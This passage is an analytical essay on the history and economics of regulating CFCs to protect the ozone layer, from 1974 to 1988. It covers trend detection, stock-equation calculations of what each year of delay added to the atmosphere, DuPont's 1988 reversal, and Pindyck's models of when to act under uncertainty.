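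In *Trend Analysis of Total Ozone*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 assessment, Hans Panofsky explained why swings in ozone make a trend hard to find. A station at Arosa in Switzerland had measured ozone for almost 50 years. Its trend was almost zero for 1936 to 1945, but for 1940 to 1949 it was a fall of 33 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone column), or about a tenth of the total. CFCs were too scarce in those years to explain the fall. Most other stations were on land in the northern hemisphere, so a movement of ozone from land to sea could look like a global loss.

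Statisticians put the standard deviation of a ten-year global trend at about 1%, and most meteorologists put it at 2% or more. A trend has to exceed about two standard deviations to be convincing, so CFCs would have had to remove 2% to 4% of the ozone in a decade to produce one. This roughly matches the threshold of 3% to 6% that UNEP gave in 1979, when the models implied a loss of about 2% to date. Even if the theory was right, the instruments should not have detected a loss yet, so the lack of a detected loss was no evidence against it. Ward granted that the measurements did not refute the theory, and argued only that they set an upper limit on the damage.

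The European Commission noted that ozone over the northern hemisphere had tended to rise since 1963, for unknown reasons. It concluded that the observed pattern did not match the models, though natural changes or other human activities might be hiding the effect of CFCs.

The 1979 forecasts show how long a government might have had to wait to measure the ozone loss. The forecasts had the loss growing from about 2% to about 8% in 35 years. If it grew evenly, by about 0.17 percentage points a year, it would have passed 3% in about 1985 and 6% in about 2002.

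The loss would also have continued after it was measured, as the federal task force had warned. Physics Today reported in 1975 that ozone would reach its lowest point ten or more years after all releases stopped, and that some effect might last a century. Donald Hunten, the physicist who chaired an early Academy panel, thought it "obvious" that production of the propellants should stop. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1975), he said that even a complete ban by 1978 would not prevent a 3% loss by 1990.

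Panofsky also warned that if governments acted only after a significant decrease in ozone, the CFCs already in the air could push the loss to intolerable levels. He wrote that meteorologists considered trend analysis an unreliable early warning, because there was about a 5% chance that a flat 20-year record could conceal a man-made loss of 4% or more. Some statisticians disagreed, and would have taken a flat record as a sign that CFCs had destroyed much less than 4%. Even if they were right, a government that waited for a measured loss would have acted only after the emissions that caused it, with more loss to come.

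Scientists could have looked for the loss near 40 kilometres instead, where every model showed it to be largest. In *Detection of Trends in the Vertical Distribution of Ozone*, another appendix to the 1982 assessment, Barrie Pittock reviewed a claim by a researcher named Heath that satellites had already found a loss there of about 5% per decade. Heath had compared satellite readings from 1970 and 1971 with a newer satellite's readings from 1978 and 1979. Pittock did not consider the result well established, because the older instrument had drifted and the sun's 11-year cycle might explain much of the difference. He estimated that another five to ten years of good satellite data should settle whether ozone was falling at that height. But scientists might have to observe ozone through a whole solar cycle to be confident that pollution was the cause.

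### The price of a short delay

Calculations from industry, the Academy and the British government supported the claim that waiting for more research would do little harm. Ward reported computer calculations for postponing action until 1978, and the Academy compared a cut in 1977 with the same cut in 1979. The British report, as the European Commission summarised it, calculated the effect of moving a complete stop from January 1979 to January 1983.

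| Calculation | What is delayed | Length of delay | Added loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, 1976 | Action on all uses worldwide | Until 1978 | 0.5% at most |
| Ward, 1976 | Action on US spray cans only | Until 1978 | Just over 0.1% |
| Academy, 1976 | A 50% cut in use and release | 2 years | One-sixth of 1% at most |
| British report, 1979 | A complete stop | 4 years | 0.1% (peak loss rises from 0.5% to 0.6%) |

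Ward called the 0.5% ozone loss undetectable and said it would peak in the mid-1980s and then shrink. He compared the 0.1% loss to moving about eight miles south, since the ozone column is naturally thinner towards the equator. The Academy estimated that its two-year delay would cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year after more than a century.

These figures would still be small under a higher forecast. The Academy based its calculation on an eventual loss of 7%. If the loss added by delay rises in proportion to the eventual loss, then at 16.5% the same two years would have added about 0.4%.

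The British figure is less secure because it assumes that CFCs had done little damage so far. It puts the peak ozone loss after a stop in 1979 at only 0.5%, although the models UNEP relied on put the existing loss at about 2%. Delaying the stop by four years raises the British peak by a fifth. The same proportional increase on a 2% loss would be 0.4%, about four times the reported increase.

On any forecast available at the time, a short delay would therefore do little harm. DuPont's reasoning also depended on production not growing and on research soon answering the question. According to the company, world production did stay below its 1974 peak through 1983, but by 1986 it had returned to its mid-1970s level.

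The expectation that research would quickly reduce the uncertainty failed much sooner. In 1974, industry planned a research programme of about three years, and Ward put its cost at more than $5 million. The Academy expected measurements already under way to reduce the uncertainty "quite considerably in the near future". Yet its forecast range widened from 18 percentage points in 1976 (2% to 20%) to 23 in 1979 (5% to 28%). In 1986, 12 years after the theory appeared, DuPont concluded that an adequate understanding would take many more years.

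In 1980 the European Commission thought a five-year delay reasonable because it would add so little ozone loss, but it also said that five years would not be enough to settle the doubts about the models. The same calculation could then have justified another five-year delay in 1985. On the Academy's figures, five consecutive two-year delays would together add ozone loss of five-sixths of 1%, even without growth in emissions, and each delay would have looked negligible when governments agreed to it.

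### Pauses with and without a deadline

The Academy set a time limit to prevent repeated postponement. If an eventual ozone loss of more than a few percent still looked like a major possibility, its committee wanted selective regulation as soon as the data became significantly more reliable. The wait was to be "in no case longer than two years". Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* (1976) reports that the chairman, John Tukey, contrasted this with the position of the manufacturers, who wanted a two-year delay in any case, whereas the committee would have shortened the wait if the science became clear earlier.

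The federal task force of 1975 had gone further by making controls the default. According to Schulz, it recommended that all uses that released the two main CFCs into the air should stop unless someone produced concrete proof against a major element of the theory within two and a half years. Industry wanted the opposite default. Ward supported a bill under which the government would have to find probable harm before it restricted anything, a requirement he called the "positive burden of proof". The default largely determines what happens while the evidence is unsettled, as it was for the next ten years, so the task force's rule would have led to controls and the industry's rule to continued use.

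American agencies used the pause to prepare. On 21 September 1976, about a week after the Academy's report, the task force met again and unanimously recommended that the agencies begin drafting rules at once. The Food and Drug Administration soon proposed to ban CFCs from hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. The agencies issued the final ban on most sprays in March 1978, 18 months after the Academy's advice and within its two-year limit.

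Other advice to wait had no such limit. Hansard (1979) records that in January 1979 the British government was discussing substitutes with manufacturers and would then "review whether further measures are necessary". The government named no date and no finding that would lead to controls. Bailey said the best time to decide was about ten years away. DuPont wanted further decisions to wait for research findings but did not say what it would do if the findings remained unclear.

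The later forecasts of 16.5% in 1979 and 5% to 9% in 1982 clearly met the Academy's condition, but the 2% to 4% forecast in 1984 arguably did not. By 1984 the United States had banned most CFC sprays, which was the kind of selective regulation the committee had in mind, so its advice gives less guidance on other uses of CFCs. But the advice shows that a government in 1976 could take uncertainty seriously and still state the conditions for ending the wait.

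### Valuable uses

CFCs worked unusually well, even in spray cans. Resources lists their safety, the steady pressure they keep until the can is empty, and the very fine spray they produce. Hydrocarbons such as butane are cheaper but highly flammable. Compressed gases lose pressure as the can empties, and pumps cannot easily make such small droplets. The European Commission added that factories would need expensive safety equipment to handle hydrocarbons, that local regulations might rule them out in cities, and that some small firms would probably close.

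Manufacturers were already replacing CFCs in spray cans on a large scale in the late 1970s. Manufacturers worldwide filled 6,027 million cans in 1978, slightly more than at the previous peak in 1974, but UNEP reports that production of the two main CFCs fell by 17% over those years. According to an industry estimate that the Commission published, CFCs propelled only 10% of spray cans in the Netherlands in 1979 and 70% in France. Dutch consumers evidently managed with other propellants, mainly hydrocarbons.

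The premise was also much truer of the United States than of Europe. Once the American ban took effect, the remaining uses were largely refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, where substitutes were harder to find. In the European Community, spray cans still accounted for 62% of CFC sales in 1979, so a European government could have made large cuts without affecting refrigeration.

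In the harder uses, CFCs were difficult to replace partly because there were no controls. DuPont wrote in 1986 that it had begun looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and had published its findings in 1980. It had identified several compounds that could replace CFCs in some uses, and one of them, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production. The company thought it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years, including the time for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment, but neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to start. The Greenpeace profile alleges that DuPont suspended its research once Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected controls. Whether or not that is right, a government that put off regulating until substitutes were available could face a long delay, because producers were waiting for regulation before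 developing them.

The value of the remaining uses was a good argument against banning them quickly. It was a weaker argument against EPA's proposed freeze, which would have let existing production continue. Under the permit system EPA favoured, a firm cleaning circuit boards could have bought permits from a firm that could more easily do without CFCs.

### Acting alone

EPA itself supplied the best evidence that one country could do little. It calculated that a 70% cut in American emissions alone would lower the eventual ozone loss only from 32% to 26%. Such a drastic and expensive cut would have prevented less than a fifth of the loss, and the American share of emissions was likely to shrink because production was growing faster abroad.

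Still, six percentage points of ozone is a lot. If the Academy's four-to-one ratio holds for such large losses, six points correspond to an increase of about 24% over existing cases of non-melanoma skin cancer. EPA's calculation shows that an American cut could not solve the problem, but it does not show that the cut would be worthless.

According to Rabin, EPA also rejected waiting because inaction by the United States could encourage inaction by foreign governments. He pointed out that European producers had responded to the American spray-can ban with a partial ban of their own, a freeze on production capacity and a promise to discuss further reductions.

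The European Community did act, but its measures were fairly weak. A decision of March 1980 required each member state to cut the CFCs it used in sprays by at least 30% from the 1976 level, but these sales had already fallen by 23% across the Community by 1979. The freeze on capacity restricted little, because European factories already had more capacity than they needed.

Deep cuts by the United States alone could also backfire. EPA feared that foreign producers might then decide the problem had shrunk enough to ignore, so it made any cuts beyond its proposed freeze conditional on similar steps abroad. It was true that no country could solve the problem alone, but this supported a conditional offer like EPA's better than it supported waiting. By 1986 DuPont likewise argued that only cooperation between countries would be effective, and it therefore called for an international agreement to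 limit emissions.

### DuPont's reversal in 1988

DuPont supported a limit on CFCs in 1986 because production was growing again and all the models predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions rose to between three and five times the level at the time. Its support did not depend on any measured loss of ozone, and it still saw no immediate hazard from existing emissions. But the company continued to demand stronger evidence for a complete phase-out, even after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

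On 22 February 1988, three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the company stood by the promise, but the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986 and that CFCs were probably responsible. Heckert wrote to the senators again on 24 March, and the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* quotes him calling the report "important new information" that justified ending production.

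The measured loss of 2.3% over 17 years was small, about 1.4% per decade. Most of the meteorologists Panofsky consulted in 1982 would not have been able to tell a loss of that size from natural variation. But it was worse than scientists had expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports losses of up to 3% over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe, and of 5% or more over parts of the Southern Hemisphere. DuPont's own analysis found that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal Protocol, even if countries made the agreed cuts in five years instead of ten.

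DuPont has kept to this explanation. In *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007), its environmental manager told Congress that the panel's report and the company's own evaluation of it had led to the phase-out. The Greenpeace profile cites profit instead, quoting the head of DuPont's Freon division on the "tremendous market potential" of replacing CFCs that regulation was about to remove from sale. The two explanations are compatible. The prospect of selling substitutes made a phase-out easier to accept, but that prospect had existed since at least the signing of the Protocol, and Heckert was still resisting deep cuts in early March. Only the panel's report explains why he changed his mind within three weeks.

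By then DuPont had CFC substitutes for some foam packaging and some cleaning of electronic circuits. It hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years, the same lead time it had given in 1986.

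## Calculating what each year of delay added

Five more years of production, while DuPont developed new refrigerants, would have added to the CFCs already in the air. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere depends on that stock, which had been building up since the 1930s and changes only a little with any single year's output. The size of the stock, the yearly release and the time the gas stays in the air therefore determine the effect of a delay.

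### The stock equation

Let B be the mass of a CFC in the atmosphere, E the mass released each year, and L the atmospheric lifetime, meaning the average time a molecule stays in the air before something destroys it. If every molecule has the same chance of destruction in a given year, the atmosphere loses a fraction 1/L of its stock annually, and

dB/dt = E − B/L

*Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs* (Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2022) gives lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and 102 years for CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂), the two main CFCs. Nearly all the destruction happens in the stratosphere. Stratospheric loss alone would give CFC-12 a lifetime of 103 years, while breakdown by sunlight in the lower atmosphere alone would give it 12,500 years. Rates of loss add, so the combined lifetime is 1/(1/103 + 1/12,500), or about 102 years. HCFC-22, the substitute that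 DuPont called CFC-22, contains hydrogen, so hydroxyl breaks it down in the lower atmosphere and its lifetime is only 11.6 years.

To solve the equation for constant emissions, multiply both sides by e^(t/L) and integrate from a starting stock B₀:

B(t) = EL + (B₀ − EL)e^(−t/L)

The stock moves from B₀ towards EL, quickly at first, then more slowly. Johnston and colleagues used 1980 releases of 309,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 433,000 tonnes of CFC-12, and starting concentrations of 170 and 285 parts per trillion respectively. One part per trillion, spread evenly through the whole atmosphere, weighs about 24,300 tonnes for CFC-11 and 21,400 tonnes for CFC-12. The starting stocks were therefore about 4.1 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 6.1 million tonnes of CFC-12.

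At constant releases, these stocks would eventually reach 16.1 million tonnes of CFC-11 (309,000 × 52) and 44.2 million tonnes of CFC-12, together about six times the 1980 total. These amounts correspond to concentrations of about 0.7 and 2.1 parts per billion. Johnston and colleagues used 0.8 and 2.2 for their case with 8 ppb of chlorine, so an equation with one box and one lifetime gives concentrations close to those used in the large models. They also noted that the gases would not approach a steady state within 100 years. The equation gives a consistent result, with CFC-12 rising only 62% of the way to its final level after a century of constant releases.

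Freezing emissions would not have stopped the stock from rising. Based on the same numbers, the atmosphere destroyed about 79,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (4.1 million ÷ 52) and 60,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1980, while 742,000 tonnes of the two entered it. To stop the rise, the world would have had to cut its releases by about 80%.

### A two-year and a ten-year wait

The simplest way to price a delay is to compare two worlds, one that stops all releases now and one that stops them after t years. Both inherit the same old stock, which decays in the same way, so the difference between them is what remains of the gas released during the wait:

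Added stock = EL(1 − e^(−t/L))

A two-year delay would have added 16.1 million × 0.0377, or about 0.61 million tonnes, of CFC-11 to the atmosphere. Industry would have released 0.62 million tonnes in those two years, so almost none of it would have been removed by the end of the delay.

If releases grow, the added stock is E₀(e^(gt) − e^(−t/L))/(g + 1/L), where E₀ is the starting rate of release and g is the continuous growth rate (0.0677 for growth of 7% a year). The table gives the total stock at the end of each wait, in millions of tonnes, starting from 10.2 million in 1980. The entries are rounded separately.

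| Gas and length of wait | Releases had stopped at the start | Flat releases | Releases growing 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, 2 years | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| CFC-12, 2 years | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Both, 2 years | 9.9 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| CFC-11, 10 years | 3.4 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| CFC-12, 10 years | 5.5 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| Both, 10 years | 8.9 | 15.8 | 18.9 |

A two-year delay adds 1.5 million tonnes of CFCs if releases stay flat and 1.6 million if they grow 7% a year, so an official considering a short delay hardly needed a growth forecast. The forecast matters much more over ten years, when the delay adds 6.9 million tonnes with flat releases and 10.0 million with growth. The larger figure is nearly as much as the atmosphere held in 1980, after half a century of production.

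A CFC-11 molecule has three chlorine atoms and a CFC-12 molecule has two, so the two-year wait adds about 0.15 ppb of chlorine. The ten-year wait adds about 0.7 ppb if releases stay flat and 1.05 ppb if they grow. For comparison, chlorine in the 1985 models had risen by 1.4 ppb over the previous twenty years.

In the three 1985 models that let temperatures respond, total ozone fell by 4.1% to 9.1% when chlorine rose from 1.3 to 8 ppb with nothing else changing, or roughly 0.6% to 1.4% per ppb. If the loss is proportional to the rise in chlorine, two years of delay meant losing another 0.1% to 0.2% of total ozone, in line with the small figures that industry and the Academy had published for short delays. Ten years meant losing another 0.4% to 1.0% if releases stayed flat, and 0.6% to 1.4% if they grew.

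These figures assume that the delayed measure is a complete stop, which few people were proposing in 1980. The equation is linear, so delaying a 50% cut adds half as much as delaying a stop. Delaying a freeze adds nothing if releases would have stayed flat anyway. With 7% growth, delaying a freeze by two years adds about 0.1 million tonnes and delaying it by ten years adds about 3 million, provided the later freeze brings releases back down to the 1980 rate. If it instead holds them at the higher rate reached by then, the added amount keeps growing. The case for freezing production quickly therefore depended on growth, whereas delaying a cut would have added to total releases even without it.

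### How long the excess lasts

Once releases stop (E = 0), each stock shrinks to e^(−t/L) of its initial size after t years. CFC-11 halves in 36 years (52 × ln 2) and CFC-12 in 71, while HCFC-22 would halve in eight.

Ten years of flat releases would add 6.9 million tonnes. About half of that would still be in the air 53 years after releases stopped, 28% after a century and 9% after two centuries. CFC-12's share of the excess would rise from about 60% at the start to nearly 80% after a hundred years, because CFC-11 disappears faster.

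People could have made this calculation in 1980, and the answer would have been much the same, or slightly worse. With the 75-year lifetime that scientists then estimated for CFC-11, ten years of flat releases add 2.9 million tonnes of the gas, compared with 2.8 million using the current estimate. The revised lifetime makes more difference to how long the added gas lasts, with 38% remaining after 50 years instead of half.

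### From factory to stratosphere

CFCs are released some time after they are made, and the delay depends on how they are used. UNFCCC's *Production and Atmospheric Release*, industry data held by the secretariat of the United Nations climate convention, estimates releases of CFC-11 by applying a typical delay to each kind of sale. Spray cans release half their gas in the year of manufacture and the rest in the next. Open-cell foam, the soft kind used in cushions, releases 83% in the first year. Refrigeration equipment holds its gas for about four and a half years on average. For closed-cell foam, the rigid kind that insulates walls, the best estimate from 1994 onwards is a loss of 3.66% a year. At that rate, a panel still holds half its gas after 19 years.

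These delays create a second stock of gas, which factories have made but products have not yet released. By the end of 1980 this stock amounted to 632,000 tonnes of CFC-11, equal to about two and a half years of releases, and nearly three-quarters of it was in closed-cell foam. Most of this gas would eventually have escaped even if every factory had closed that day. By the end of 1987 the stock had grown to 989,000 tonnes.

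Storage in products also delayed some of the emissions from growing production. In 1987 companies produced 382,000 tonnes of CFC-11 but products released only 311,000, and most of the difference went into insulation. In 2000 companies produced only 9,900 tonnes, but products released 44,800. Counting only the CFC-11 in the air at the end of a delay would therefore have left out the gas still stored in building insulation.

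The next delay is the few years that air takes to travel from the ground into the stratosphere and spread towards the poles. Most of that air returns before rising high enough for sunlight to break up its CFCs. The average molecule therefore spends decades in the lower atmosphere, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) describes. The lifetimes of 52 and 102 years already include those decades, so adding them again would count them twice. The few years of the first ascent still have to be added when estimating the date at which stratospheric chlorine peaks.

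The stock peaks well after releases do, because it keeps growing for as long as releases exceed destruction. In the UNFCCC figures, releases of CFC-11 peaked twice, at 321,400 tonnes in 1974 and 314,500 tonnes in 1988. The stock equation, using those yearly releases and a 52-year lifetime, puts the maximum stock at the end of 1993. Releases that year were 158,000 tonnes, half their 1988 level, but still exceeded the roughly 109,000 tonnes that the atmosphere destroyed. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the NASA scientist Paul Newman puts the peak of all ozone-depleting substances in 2000. That was twelve years after the second peak in CFC-11 releases, even though governments had agreed during those years to phase CFCs out.

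### What production actually did

Which column of the table to use, the flat or the growing one, depended on the date. *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, compiled by the industry research programme AFEAS, lists output by year from 1931. The table below adds its figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12. The last column gives the stock of CFC-11, calculated by applying the equation to the UNFCCC releases year by year.

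| Period | Production of the two gases, first and last year (thousand tonnes) | Average change a year | CFC-11 in the air at the end (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 149 to 813 | +13% | 2.3 |
| 1974–1982 | 813 to 599 | −4% | 4.0 |
| 1982–1987 | 599 to 807 | +6% | 5.0 |

Despite its title, the AFEAS table does not cover the whole world. Its figures for the two gases match those that UNFCCC attributes to reporting companies only. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which collected the industry's returns for 1981, separately estimated output in most of the remaining countries. The missing countries probably explain much of the gap between the 251,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that UNFCCC shows released in 1980 and the 309,000 tonnes that Johnston and colleagues assumed. The table is more reliable for the direction of trends than for totals.

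In the middle period, production fell by a quarter while the amount of CFC-11 in the air rose by about three-quarters. An official who watched only production would have seen a shrinking problem, even as the gas accumulated.

The assumption that emissions were growing was best supported in 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their paper. Output had grown almost twentyfold since 1950, somewhat faster than Rowland's later account suggests. It then fell by 14% in 1975, regained half of that loss in 1976, and declined every year from 1977 to 1982. When EPA proposed its freeze in October 1980, production of the two main gases was 21% below its peak and still falling. A freeze would have constrained output very little over the next two years, at least worldwide, so postponing it added little to emissions. Delay mattered more from 1983, because output grew every year until 1987, when it came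 within 1% of the 1974 record.

Sales by use explain why total CFC-11 sales fell and then rose. Annual sales for sprays, open-cell foam and other quick-release uses fell from about 293,000 tonnes in 1974 to 156,000 in 1982, while sales for closed-cell foam rose from 62,000 to 95,000 tonnes. The fall in sprays hid this growth until sales for quick-release uses stopped shrinking. By 1987 closed-cell foam accounted for 160,000 tonnes, about two-fifths of all CFC-11 sold.

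### Rand's forecast of 7% growth

Rand published its forecast of 7% annual growth in American production in June 1980, in the middle of this decline. Rabin reports that Rand expected US emissions to more than double by 1990, with solvents and both kinds of foam growing much faster than average.

AFEAS does not list American production separately, so Rand's figure of 7% annual growth can be checked against its table only in combination with the 9% that industry data suggested for other countries. If the United States made a third of the world total, in line with its share of emissions, those rates would have raised world production by about 75% between 1980 and 1987. In the table, output of all five CFCs rose by 38%, and output of the two main ones by 26%. Later years are not a fair test, because by 1989 controls and DuPont's decision to leave the business were affecting production.

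The forecast did better on the uses Rand had studied, which excluded spray cans because the United States had just banned most of them. Worldwide sales of CFC-11 for closed-cell foam grew by nearly 10% a year from 1980 to 1987, and production of CFC-113, mainly a solvent for cleaning electronics, grew by about 12%, so Rand was roughly right about where the growth would come from. But the total for all five gases fell until 1982 before growing by 7.6% a year, and the combined forecast was wrong about how soon the growth would show in the world total.

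That timing error matters for EPA's forecast of a 32% eventual ozone loss, which assumed growth until 1990. By 1987 about half the expected growth had not occurred. But the stall also led forecasters to underestimate later growth. In 1985 Johnston and colleagues wrote that estimates of long-term growth for the two main gases rarely exceeded 3%, though they thought including other gases might raise the effective rate. Production of the two main gases then grew by 15% in two years. The choice between no growth and 3% growth contributed to a threefold range in the amount of CFCs calculated to be in the air 80 years later, so misjudging the market could distort a forecast as much as misjudging the chemistry.

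For the 1980s as a whole, the flat column is closer to actual releases. According to UNFCCC figures, products released 2.7 million tonnes of CFC-11 from 1981 to 1990. The total would have been 2.5 million tonnes if releases had stayed at the 1980 rate, and 3.7 million if they had grown 7% a year.

### Ten years of delay and fifty years of imbalance

*A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* (Ha-Duong et al.) studies an earlier phase-out and makes the rough claim that ten years without a decision produced a fifty-year imbalance. The stock equation can check this if "imbalance" means how long the atmosphere holds more CFCs than when the delay began.

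If releases stay flat from 1980 and stop completely ten years later, the combined stock of the two gases takes another 34 years to fall back to 10.2 million tonnes, so it stays above that level for 44 years. With 7% growth in releases before the stop, it stays above that level for 57 years. Fifty years is a reasonable round figure between the two.

The ratio is roughly five to one because the stock rises much faster than it falls. In 1980 it was growing by about 600,000 tonnes a year. If all releases stopped after a ten-year delay, it would at first shrink by only about 210,000 tonnes a year, and more slowly after that. The ratio is similar for short delays, since two years of constant releases keep the stock above its starting level for about ten years.

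The excursion lasts much longer for CFC-12 than for CFC-11, which the average does not show. With flat releases, it lasts 31 years for CFC-11 and 57 for CFC-12, and growth of 7% lengthens these to 41 and 74. The actual releases of CFC-11 from 1978 to 1987, followed by a hypothetical stop, give 35 years. The claim therefore overstates the duration for CFC-11 and understates it for CFC-12. It also covers only how long the excess lasts, not how large it is, and the excess from a two-year delay would be small for most of the fifty years.

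CFC concentrations will stay above their 1980 levels for longer than fifty years, because releases did not stop in 1990. Burkholder and colleagues give concentrations for about 2020 of 224 parts per trillion for CFC-11 and 497 for CFC-12, compared with 170 and 285 in 1980. If releases had stopped after 2020, CFC-11 would return to its 1980 level in about 2034 and CFC-12 in about 2077.

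## Choosing between waiting, partial controls and full controls

CFCs released during a delay stay in the air for decades, and no later decision can remove them. This favors acting now, but firms could not then recover the money they spent on replacing CFCs if the chemicals proved harmless. A government deciding whether to act now or later has to weigh these two irreversible effects.

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the economist Robert Pindyck argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the irreversibility of both policy costs and environmental damage. It compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually act later. Sunk costs, such as machinery that firms scrap to comply with a rule, are a reason to wait until the need is clearer. Lasting damage is a reason to act sooner, because preventing it has what Pindyck calls a "sunk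 benefit". He traces the argument about lasting damage to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and to Claude Henry, who published it in 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's paper.

One argument is that society should pollute less at first if the pollutant is permanent and its harm uncertain. Pindyck describes a 1992 model by Charles Kolstad in which this holds when controls have no sunk cost, and the faster people learn, the lower early emissions should be. But if part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can justify either higher or lower early emissions, depending on the amounts involved.

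### Both irreversibilities in one calculation

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through an invented example. Industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and each ton in the environment now does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the harm will be $10 or $30 from then on, with each equally likely. Ending all emissions costs $2 billion, none of which can be recovered. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant disappears each year.

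Waiting is slightly better than ending emissions now, even though ending them now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because it would cost $2 billion and prevent harm worth $2.5 billion on average. A government that waits, and then acts only if the harm is $30, postpones the $2 billion and has an even chance of never paying it. That saves $1.33 billion in present value. In exchange, the government accepts $0.82 billion of harm from ten more years of emissions and $0.42 billion from the emissions it would allow to continue if the harm proved low.

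The table varies the rate of decay and the possible harm, with amounts in billions of dollars. The first four rows are Pindyck's, and the last applies his formula to another case.

| Decay a year | Possible harm per ton | Saved by waiting | Harm added by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait, by 0.09 |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act, by 0.16 |
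| 2% | $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait, by 0.51 |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.99 | Wait, by 0.34 |
| 2% | $10 or $50 | 1.33 | 1.66 | Act, by 0.33 |

The two decay rates happen to be almost exactly those of the main CFCs. The atmosphere destroys about 1.9% of its CFC-11 and 1.0% of its CFC-12 each year. All else equal, a government would narrowly prefer to wait if the pollutant lasted as long as CFC-11, and to act if it lasted as long as CFC-12.

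The third and fourth rows support the advocates of delay. Spreading the possible harm more widely around the same average makes waiting more attractive, even for the longer-lived pollutant. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the harm turns out to be high, the government adopts the policy whether or not it waited. Waiting helps when the harm turns out to be low, because the government has avoided spending the money. The value of waiting therefore depends on how low the harm could be.

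The principle holds only if the average stays the same. Much of the uncertainty that the Academy left out in 1979 was about larger ozone losses, and including those losses raises both the average and the spread. In the last row, the high outcome rises from $30 to $50 while the low one stays the same, and acting at once becomes the better choice. An official therefore needs to know whether the uncertainty is about larger or smaller losses, as well as how large it is.

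Pindyck also made a stronger argument for waiting, using a model in which information about the harm never stops arriving. In that model, the government should wait until the harm reaches a certain multiple of the ordinary break-even level. The multiple depends on the discount rate, the trend in the harm and its volatility. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and volatility of 20% a year, the multiple is two. A longer-lived pollutant has a lower break-even level but the same multiple.

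These results depend heavily on the assumption that the whole cost is sunk. Pindyck also considered policies that a government can repeal, recovering part of the cost. In the first row of the table, acting now becomes the better choice if the government can recover about three-quarters of the $2 billion by repealing the policy after ten years. If the entire cost is a running expense, such as a more expensive substitute that firms can stop buying, acting now is better by $0.16 billion. Whether to wait for better forecasts of ozone loss therefore depended partly on what kind of control a government was considering.

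### The probability that justifies acting

Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the information will arrive before the delay does much harm and could change the government's choice. Suppose that officials would take CFCs out of hair spray for any eventual ozone loss between 2% and 20%. Research that moves the estimate within that range would not change that decision, though it may matter a great deal for the decision on refrigerators.

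A simple rule follows if the wait is certain to reveal the truth. Let p be the probability that controls will prove necessary. Let K be the cost wasted if the government acts now and they prove unnecessary, and let L (no longer the lifetime of a gas) be the extra harm if it waits and they prove necessary. Acting now is a mistake only if controls prove unnecessary, so its expected loss is (1 − p)K. Waiting is a mistake only if they prove necessary, so its expected loss is pL. Acting now is better when

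pL > (1 − p)K, or p > K/(K + L)

The critical probability, which is the right-hand side of the second inequality, depends only on the ratio of K to L. This weakens the argument that a short delay did little harm, because a short period of needless controls also costs little. Even if two more years of growth in CFC use would add only a small ozone loss, an official still has to compare that loss with the cost of a two-year freeze.

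If K = 10 and L = 40 (illustrative values, not estimates for CFCs), the critical probability is 10/50, or 0.20. If a new forecast cuts the predicted harm to a third, L falls to 13.3 and the critical probability rises to 10/23.3, or about 0.43. An official who puts p between 0.20 and 0.43 should then act on the old forecast but wait on the new one. The new forecast doesn't change the decision for other officials, who should wait if their p is below that range and act if it is above.

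A lower forecast would probably also reduce p, since a small loss is less likely to require controls. That makes a reversal more likely than it appears from these numbers. But officials in 1984 had good reason to doubt that the latest forecast would last. If they thought both values of L equally likely, they should have used the average, 26.7, which gives a critical probability of 0.27.

The rule overstates the benefit of waiting because it assumes that research will settle the question. Suppose instead that research will do so in time with probability q, and that the government will adopt the controls if the question remains unsettled. Waiting then saves K only if the controls are unnecessary and research shows this in time, so the expected saving falls to q(1 − p)K. The critical probability becomes qK/(qK + L). With q = 0.25, it is about 0.06 when L is 40 and 0.16 when L is 13.3. An official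 who puts p at 0.25 should therefore adopt the controls without waiting under either forecast.

Ozone research in the early 1980s was closer to this slower case. Laboratories produced results that could have changed a decision, but they did not settle the question. A government that had waited until 1984, seen a forecast of 2% to 4% ozone loss and dropped the idea of controls would have had to reopen the question within a year. The rule assumes that new information is correct. Waiting is less valuable when that information may later prove wrong, because it can lead to a mistaken choice.

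The Academy published something close to an estimate of p in 1979. According to Rabin, it put the chance that eventual ozone loss would exceed 30% at three in four if releases kept growing by 7% a year. That probability is well above all the illustrative thresholds. But world production was falling at the time, and new laboratory rates reduced the Academy's central estimate just over a year later, so an official would have been right to use a lower probability.

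### Hammitt's analysis of the timing problem

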